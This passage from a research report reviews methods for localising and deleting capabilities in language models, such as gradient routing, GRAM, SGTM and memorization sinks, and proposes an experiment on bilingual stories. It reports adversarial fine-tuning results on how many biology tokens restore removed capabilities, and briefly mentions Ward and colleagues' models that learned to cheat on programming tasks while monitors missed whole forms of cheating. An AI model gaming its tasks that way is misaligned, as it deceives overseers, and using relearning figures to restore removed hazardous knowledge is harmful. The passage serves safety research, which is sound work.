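The result looks even stronger given how much restricted text GRAM's core trained on. Labelled restricted batches appeared three or four times as often as usual, and half of them also updated the core. With unlabelled batches included, restricted text updated the core at least two and a half times as often as it updated the filtered model, yet the core ended up worse at predicting such text.

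This fits absorption in the broad sense, and Roland and colleagues favour that explanation, though they note that nobody has tested it directly. They list no control that has the same modules but no routing. The closest is the stories experiment in which every restricted story updated the core, but those stories all had labels, which determined when each module ran.

As with SGTM, the core may instead have learned some of the restricted material in a form that works only when the modules are on, because all four were on for every unlabelled example. Roland and colleagues report this test only with all the modules deleted, so it also does not show how well the network performed on the restricted domains before deletion.

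GRAM needed a different design to do well here, so Roland and colleagues reduced each module from 10% of the baseline's neurons per layer to 1.25%, and the core to 95%. Deleting larger modules that ran on half of all general text might have removed too much general ability. They also chose the missing labels at random, which is the easiest case, and leave less random errors to future work.

### Removing single sources

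Averages over a whole domain cannot show whether a method removes one document's contribution while keeping the information it shares with other documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) tests this on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, 500 "backbone" neurons are active on all text. Each article also activates 100 "sink" neurons from a pool of 8,000, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title.

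There are no gradient masks, so every article can update the backbone. Ghosal and colleagues offer an explanation close to absorption in the broad sense. Training on other articles rarely overwrites what an article's sinks have learned, so the sinks learn that article's unique facts first. The error on those facts then disappears, and whatever the backbone had learned of them fades.

They measure knowledge of a fact by the truth ratio:

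$$\text{TR} = \frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{\text{average } P(\text{plausible wrong answers})}$$

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer, and an adjusted value above 1 counts as knowing the fact. An article is "removed" by replacing its sinks with those of the most similar other article. Most facts found only in the removed article then disappeared, while facts shared with other articles survived. Some facts from the removed article also survived, but a model retrained without that article could predict those too.

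These tests switch sinks off without deleting them. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest permanent deletion, but each sink neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles. Deleting one article's 100 sinks would remove at least one sink from roughly 70% of the other articles, though usually only one or two of their 100. The method also needs a source label for every article, so it provides little evidence about unlabelled data.

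The design grew out of *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which tries to stop models from memorising repeated text. In one experiment, the training data contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, along with 20,000 other stories. After the researchers removed the sinks, the loss on the repeated stories rose to about two thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. On new stories, the model performed as well as one trained normally and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Even filtering with perfect labels was therefore not an upper bound on performance here, because the repeated stories also taught general skills.

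The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels that identify the stories, but worked much less well at 50%. These labels were wrong rather than missing, so they sent stories to the wrong sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried gradient masking and found that it harmed performance on new stories even before ablation. Ablation harmed performance further, and this effect grew during training, which they attribute to the rest of the network adapting to the module. Their version kept the two kinds of data strictly apart and included no training without the module. SGTM and GRAM both include such training, so the criticism applies to them less directly.

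*Redirection for Erasing Memory* (Schoepf et al., 2025) starts from a classifier that has already learned from corrupted data. The method adds new parameters, redirects the effect of the corruption into them and then drops them. The evaluation varies how regular the corruption is and how much of it the developer has discovered. According to Shilov and colleagues, the method still works when only half of the corrupted examples are known. It is meant to restore correct answers that the corruption had spoiled, so a good score means that the classifier has regained an ability, whereas a good score for removing virology knowledge would mean that the model had lost one. Because the network has already learned the corruption, the experiment tests whether the method can move existing knowledge, not whether a module prevents the rest of the network from learning it.

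### Relearning tests

To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything. They measured how much data this took.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
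| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU scrambles a finished model's internal states on forget text. The biology capability returned about seven times as fast after RMU as after SGTM. Recovering it after SGTM took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training set, which contained about 137 million biology tokens. An attack of that size is closer to training the model again than to restoring access to a capability it still had.

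SGTM leads the weak filter by only 25 steps, which general damage might explain. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was as high as SGTM's. In the later stages, SGTM relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model.

Roland and colleagues instead used the same amount of data at every model size. For the specialist domains, they used about half a million tokens from each, passed over them up to 200 times and kept the best result. These tokens made up about 22% of a domain's training data at 50 million parameters but only 0.2% at 5 billion. Larger models recovered less, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expected from the shrinking share alone.

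### Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach it?

*Selective modularity* proposes adversarial fine-tuning to verify before deployment that a capability is gone. Roland and colleagues likewise use it to tell removal from suppression. The reasoning is that a small amount of text cannot teach a whole subject, so if the capability returns quickly, the knowledge must still have been in the model.

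A network may also recover quickly because it learns related subjects easily. In the stories study, fine-tuning raised the ratio of filtered models from 0.78 to 0.87, even though they had never seen the removed topics.

Therefore, only recovery beyond that level is a sign of hidden knowledge. The same fine-tuning brought MaxEnt to 0.98, which is evidence that much of the knowledge had survived. GRAM reached 0.86, so this test showed no sign of hidden knowledge in its core.

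This comparison depends on the filtered model being a fair control. Fine-tuning may first repair general damage from ablation, which would look like recovered knowledge, or the damaged network may learn more slowly, which would hide knowledge that had survived. Matching the models on general loss, as Shilov and colleagues did, solves part of this problem.

What the test measures also matters. Ghosal and colleagues trained a version of their 2026 model on the Harry Potter books, switched off the books' sinks, fine-tuned on some of the text and measured the loss on other passages. The model relearned at almost the same rate as one that had never seen the books. By contrast, fewer than ten fine-tuning steps undid negative preference optimisation, a method that trains a finished model to make the forget text less likely. Measuring loss on separate passages rules out memorisation of the fine-tuning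 text, but not ordinary learning, since names and style carry over between passages.

Adversarial prompts avoid some of the difficulty because they change no parameters. A prompt can still supply the answer, so Ghosal and colleagues divided the length of the text the model reproduced by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. A high ratio means the model supplied most of the text. With the sinks off, the ratio was about the same as for the model that had never seen the books. But prompts may miss knowledge that only fine-tuning can bring back.

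Whether the tokens reveal the knowledge or teach it matters less to a developer worried about misuse than how many an attacker needs, since 13 million are easier to collect than 92 million. The distinction matters a great deal for absorption, because knowledge taught during the test is not evidence of what the rest of the network learned before it. When labels are incomplete, the control also has to be a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A model trained on imperfectly filtered data has learned from the same unlabelled examples, so a modular network could match it without having absorbed any of them.

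## Which experiments would tell absorption from its rivals?

At least eight explanations could account for a network losing a capability when developers delete its target module. To tell them apart, researchers need tests for which the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Why the ablated network lacks the capability | Result that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Deleting any part of that size would hurt | Deleting random parts of the same size and depth harms the capability as much |
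| Direct routing of labelled data | The masks kept labelled examples out of the rest, and the unlabelled ones were too few to matter | With fewer labels, the rest learns as much as a network trained on filtered data |
| Capacity split | Parallel parts each learned a portion | A no-routing control loses as much |
| Suppressed copy | The rest holds the capability but needs a signal from the module to use it | The capability returns with a signal that carries no knowledge of its own |
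| Offsetting | The rest learned to push against the module's output | The ablated network does worse than one that never saw forget data |
| Pre-empted exploration | The model never tried the unlabelled behaviour | The protection disappears when all networks train on the same fixed examples |
| Inoculation | The module already predicted the unlabelled examples, which left little error | The module protects the rest only from what it can already predict |
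| Narrow absorption | The module's features attracted a larger share of each update | Facts that occur only in unlabelled data still end up mostly in the module |

Several of these can be true at once, so a good experiment should also measure how much each one contributes.

### Comparing the module with other parts

Researchers can test for general damage by deleting other parts of the same network. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, did this with a GPT-2 model that has to choose between adding, subtracting and copying. Deleting 12 selected attention heads lowered the rate of correct choices by 4.0 percentage points. Deleting random sets of 12 heads, with the same number in each layer as the original set, lowered it by 0.4 points on average and 1.5 at most across 60 sets.

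If the chosen heads were another random set, ablating them would have only a 1 in 61 chance of doing the most harm. Lu and colleagues also chose the heads on separate data, so the search could not inflate the result. But the loss was only 4 points, so although the test shows that these heads matter more than others, it does not show that they account for the whole behaviour.

In a modular network, the equivalent is to delete many random sets of neurons and heads outside the target module, matched to it in number and layer. None of the gradient routing studies described so far reports this. Some of the sets should also match the module in how much deleting them damages performance on general text, since otherwise the module may look special only because the network relies on it more for everything.

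A no-routing control tests for capacity split. Ward and colleagues ran one in each of their main experiments, but the virology experiment and GRAM's test with half the labels missing both lack one.

Ideally, the control differs from the routed network only in its masks. A second difference can easily enter, as in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), which compares a network that learns how much each layer should draw on earlier ones with a control whose weights ignore the content of the input. But the control received these weights only at evaluation, while the other network trained with its own from the start, so the comparison reflects both differences, as the paper acknowledges.

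He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model whose four modules can exchange information only through a shared channel, and let it learn how much of the channel each module gets. As a baseline, they trained four more models from the start with each module's share set at one fifth and the last fifth left empty. The modules used each other's messages in both versions, so this did not depend on the learned shares. For their main models, He and Wu also fixed the test cases, the place of intervention and the metrics before evaluating anything.

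The counterpart in gradient routing would be to apply the masks at random, so that the same number of examples update only the module but are chosen regardless of content. If random masks protected the rest of the network as well as real labels do, the protection could not come from what the labelled examples have in common.

### Removing labels at random or by subtype

If the masks alone explain a result, the rest of the network should learn more as fewer examples are labelled, until it has learned as much as a network trained on filtered data. Cloud and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Ward and colleagues all varied the fraction of examples that were labelled, and in most of their tests the rest of the network learned much less than that. This is good evidence that the masks do more than stop the rest of the network from learning from labelled examples.

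However, these studies do not separate inoculation from narrow absorption, because they removed the labels at random. The module could both predict the unlabelled examples and attract the learning from them.

Withholding labels from a whole subtype is more informative. Suppose developers label texts on influenza and coronaviruses but none on herpes. The module learns what a capsid is from the labelled texts, so it can already predict general statements about capsids in a herpes paper, and inoculation keeps the rest of the network from learning them. But the module cannot predict that herpes viruses hide in nerve cells if no labelled text mentions it.

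Inoculation does not protect against learning that fact, so the module and the rest of the network should each learn as much of it as they would without routing. Under narrow absorption, the module should learn most of it, because neurons that already respond strongly to viruses get larger gradients.

Ward and colleagues' monitors missed whole forms of cheating, but pre-empted exploration and the anchor penalties make those results harder to interpret. None of the studies above includes a controlled version of this test for knowledge.

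### Fixing the examples

Training every network on the same examples rules out pre-empted exploration. Pretraining studies already do this, as did Ward and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. In reinforcement learning, researchers could record the attempts from one run and train other networks on the recording, but the recorded attempts would gradually become less like those the other networks would have made.

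Fixed examples also let us specify exactly how a module can protect the rest of the network. On an unlabelled example, the gradient for the rest of the network depends on the example, the parameters outside the module and the module's contribution to the forward pass, but not on how much the module is about to change.

Suppose we save the module's parameters at every step of a training run. We then train a fresh copy of the rest of the network from the same starting values, on the same data in the same order, and at each step we load the module parameters saved at that step. The copy would end up identical to the original, barring complications such as an optimiser that limits the combined size of all gradients.

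Narrow absorption can therefore protect the rest only by changing what the module predicts later. The practical question is where the module got its predictions: from labelled examples, or from taking more than an equal share of the learning from unlabelled ones. Four conditions help to separate these:

- **Module off on unlabelled forget data.** Neither mechanism can protect the rest. DEMix comes close to this condition.
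- **Module on, but only labelled data update it.** The module can protect the rest only with what it learned from labelled examples. Frozen inoculation adapters are similar, except that they stop learning altogether.
- **Module on, with equal steps.** Unlabelled data update the module, but the researchers scale its step so that it improves the prediction only as much as the step for the rest does.
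- **Module on, with normal updates.** This is standard gradient routing.

The difference between the last two conditions isolates narrow absorption. Ward and colleagues compare GRAFT with a frozen adapter, which is closer to comparing the second condition with the fourth.

### Measuring which parameters learned

The equal-steps condition needs a measure of how much each part's update contributes. A suitable measure of the rest's share is:

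$$s = \frac{g_R\cdot\Delta_R}{g_R\cdot\Delta_R + g_M\cdot\Delta_M}$$

Here $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_M$ are the parameter changes that unlabelled forget examples cause in the rest of the network and in the module. The vectors $g_R$ and $g_M$ are the average gradients for the same parameters on a separate set of forget texts. For small steps, each product estimates how much that part's change affects the loss on forget data in general.

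One can measure the changes that the unlabelled forget examples cause by running an optimiser step twice from the same state, once with them and once without, and subtracting one result from the other. Unlike the gradient norms of Shilov and colleagues, this takes account of the optimiser. Gradients that point in opposite directions also cancel when averaged over many texts.

A simpler measure is the size of the change in a part's weights divided by the size of the weights. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) applied it to language models before and after training for reasoning. The amount of change in a layer's weights did not track the shift in its internal organisation. A target module's weights could likewise change a great deal without the module learning much of the capability, so this measure is weaker evidence than the share $s$. None of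 the gradient routing studies described above reports either measure.

### Putting the module back

Deleting a module tests whether the network needs it. Adding it to a network that never saw the forget data tests whether the module is enough on its own. Sun and colleagues score such tests by how much of the gap between an untrained and a trained model one part can close:

$$E = \frac{F(\text{base with the part added}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained model}) - F(\text{base})}$$

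In their work, $F$ measures an internal state associated with following instructions, but it could also be a score on virology questions. A score of 1 means full recovery. A module that only detects that a text is about viruses would score close to 0, because the base model has no knowledge of viruses for the module to activate.

Ward and colleagues came close to this test when they ran Qwen3-8B with only its forget adapter on top of the frozen model. They concluded that by the end of training the cheating lay entirely in that adapter. All of that cheating was labelled, so the result is evidence of localisation but not of absorption.

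Moving a module into another network is a harder test to interpret when the module was trained together with the rest of its original network, as in GRAM or SGTM. If the module fails in the new network, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be incompatible with that network.

Restoration experiments need random controls as much as deletion experiments do. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests on a Qwen model, copying in part of the right internal state led to the correct choice every time, but matched random replacements also did so in 86% of cases.

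Researchers should also vary the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found in behavioural tests that what a language model learns about a fact depends on the task. It then looked for parameters that are necessary and sufficient for one fact in one task, and that can be removed without affecting other facts or the same fact in other tasks. So a model that fails multiple-choice questions on virology after ablation may still be able to write a laboratory protocol.

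### What a transplant can reveal

He and Wu designed a transplant experiment for cases where deletion cannot show which module performs the computation. In their model, one module encodes who holds each object and another encodes where each person is. The network has to combine the two to answer "Where is the football?"

In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu took the first module's message from the second story and inserted it into the first. There are three possible outcomes:

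- If the receiving module ignores the message, the answer is "room".
- If it only passes on an answer that the first module has worked out, the answer is "kitchen".
- If it takes the name Bill from the message and looks him up in its own memory, the answer is "hospital".

Across 2,048 such cases, 97% of the answers were of the "hospital" kind. He and Wu had also checked the method on networks built to work in a known way, and it gave the correct result in all 4,096 cases.

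Their results also show how deletion can mislead in both directions. When they added a second route between the modules, switching off the channel made one model get only 22 more of 512 answers wrong, and another only 6 more. Transplanted messages still changed 76 answers in the first model and 134 in the second to the predicted alternative, so the networks were using a channel they hardly needed.

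In the main models, which had no second route, switching off the channel reduced accuracy on two-step questions to between 21% and 27%. The receiving module's own memory contained enough information to reach about 46% to 53%. These networks therefore did worse than their remaining knowledge allowed, and the same could happen in an ablated modular network.

### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a new proposal made for this report. It uses the bilingual stories of Shilov and colleagues, the two equal adapters of Ward and colleagues, and a transplant modelled on He and Wu's.

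An experiment could start by training a model with 40 million parameters on English stories only, using a vocabulary of 4,096 word pieces built from those stories, and then freezing it. Spanish stories with their accents removed can use the same word pieces, so the embeddings need no further training. With the model and its embeddings frozen, neither can learn Spanish.

The experimenter would next add two adapters of the same design, each with 512 neurons in each of the model's 12 layers, or about 9.4 million parameters. One is the target module and the other belongs to the rest of the network. Training would use equal amounts of English and Spanish, with a random quarter of the Spanish labelled. In every condition, the module would be off for the same quarter of the English stories, so that switching it off could not explain a difference between conditions.

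After training, delete the module and measure how much Spanish remains:

$$K=\frac{L_{\text{English only}}-L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{English only}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

Each $L$ is a loss on new Spanish stories. The first comes from a network that never trained on Spanish, and the last from an intact network trained on all the Spanish data without masks. A value of 0 means the ablated network does no better on these stories than the first network, and 1 means it does as well as the last.

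The table shows what the earlier toy models predict for six conditions, with five runs of each. The additive model represents inoculation alone, while the product model adds narrow absorption. Loss does not change in proportion to the toy models' output, so the order of the results matters more than the exact values.

| Condition | Inoculation alone | With narrow absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Standard routing | 0.43 | 0.25 |
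| Equal steps on unlabelled Spanish | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Random masks | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| No masks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only labelled Spanish updates the module | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Module off on unlabelled Spanish | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most important comparison is between the first two rows. If standard routing leaves less Spanish in the rest of the network than equal steps do, the uneven division of updates must have contributed to the protection.

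The other explanations predict different patterns. If the masks only keep labelled Spanish out, standard routing should leave about as much Spanish as switching the module off does. A capacity split alone would make standard routing no better than using no masks. Offsetting could push $K$ below 0. Pre-empted exploration cannot occur here because the stories are fixed.

One can test for general damage by deleting 512 random neurons per layer, drawn from both adapters, and repeating this 60 times. If deleting the module raises the Spanish loss relative to the English loss no more than these random deletions do, the result is not evidence of localisation.

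One test for a suppressed copy is to replace the module's output in each layer with its average over many Spanish texts. This average can signal that a text is in Spanish but carries no information about the next word. If much of the network's Spanish ability returns, the rest of the network had learned Spanish and was missing only that signal.

### Planted facts and swapped modules

The second part of the experiment tests where new learning from unlabelled data goes. It starts with two copies of a network trained with standard routing and continues training both on new stories that include 400 invented animals. Each animal has one of eight colours, but the colours differ between the two sets of stories. A "tolvo", for example, is always green in the first copy's stories and always red in the second's. The animals appear only in unlabelled Spanish.

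The experimenter then swaps the modules. If the first network, with the second network's module in place, predicts that a tolvo is red, the fact is mostly in the module; if it predicts green, the fact is mostly in the rest of the network.

Let $D$ be how strongly an unswapped network prefers its own colour to the other network's, measured as a difference in log-probability. Let $D_{\text{swap}}$ be how strongly a swapped network prefers the module's colour to that of the rest. If the contributions of the two parts simply add up, then:

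$$\text{share held by the rest} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{D_{\text{swap}}}{D}\right)$$

The module can predict that a colour is coming but not which one, so inoculation does not keep the rest of the network from learning these facts. If inoculation is the only mechanism, the rest should hold about half of what the network learns about them, as it should on average in networks trained without masks. Under narrow absorption, it should hold less than half. If the module's neurons respond three times as strongly to the relevant text as the other neurons do, the two-neuron calculation puts the rest's share at 0.1.

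The swap avoids many of the problems with ablation. Because both modules can handle Spanish, the network does not lose the language. A suppressed copy in the rest of the network should still receive its usual signal, so the test can detect it.

The parts should still fit together because both networks came from the same one, but the experimenters would have to check. The result counts only if swapped networks predict ordinary stories nearly as well as unswapped ones, within a margin fixed in advance.

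The method also needs testing on cases with a known answer. If the animals appear only in labelled Spanish, the share held by the rest of the network should be close to 0. If unlabelled Spanish does not update the module, that share should be close to 1. Adding animals that appear only in English would show whether the module absorbs Spanish in particular or new facts in general.

The two parts of the experiment could give conflicting results. The module might absorb most of the planted facts, while the rest of the network retains at least as much Spanish under standard routing as under equal steps. Narrow absorption would then be real, but too weak or too late in training to explain the protection.

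The training requires modest compute. Each run on 1.2 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly an hour on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the 30 main runs would take about 30 hours on one processor. The copies need only short extra training.

### Labels that fail systematically

In this experiment the missing labels are random, but real classifiers make systematic errors. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text. More than half of what it flags is harmless, and using it as a filter removes over 8% of the training data. A developer who wanted fewer false alarms would have to let more hazardous text through.

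The texts that a classifier misses are likely to be those least similar to the ones it catches. The module would then have the fewest relevant features for the texts where absorption is most needed. Ward and colleagues also list this as a limitation of their fine-tuning experiment, which used random labels, whereas realistic errors depend on context.

Researchers could repeat the proposed experiment with labels missing for whole topics, such as all Spanish stories about the sea. This would show how quickly protection weakens as the unlabelled texts become less like the labelled ones. Developers would still not know how far their own unlabelled data differ from their labelled data, because nobody knows what the classifier missed.

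### Capabilities that share machinery

*Selective modularity* calls capabilities entangled when learning one is intrinsically linked to learning another. For example, a network uses knowledge of genetics and molecular biology to predict both biology textbooks and virology papers. If the virology module learns this shared knowledge, deleting the module makes the network worse at predicting textbooks. If the rest of the network learns it, the network can relearn virology faster after losing the module.

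Absorption does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because the features that absorb unlabelled virology may also absorb harmless biology. Ward and colleagues point out that the forget adapter can also learn skills useful for the intended task, because unflagged examples update both adapters. In the four variants of their programming tasks where the forget adapter barely affected cheating, deleting it still lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, possibly because this removed some of those skills.

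The proposed experiment largely avoids entanglement. No other skill depends on the colour of a tolvo, and a network can tell stories in English without knowing Spanish. A clean result would therefore leave open whether a module can absorb virology without also absorbing much of the rest of biology.

*Selective modularity* suggests measuring entanglement by finding the lowest loss a network can reach on one task while remaining incapable of another. If every network that cannot do virology has a high loss on ordinary biology, no way of dividing the updates will produce a network that is good at ordinary biology but incapable of virology. The agenda also raises the question of whether such measures vary between training runs.
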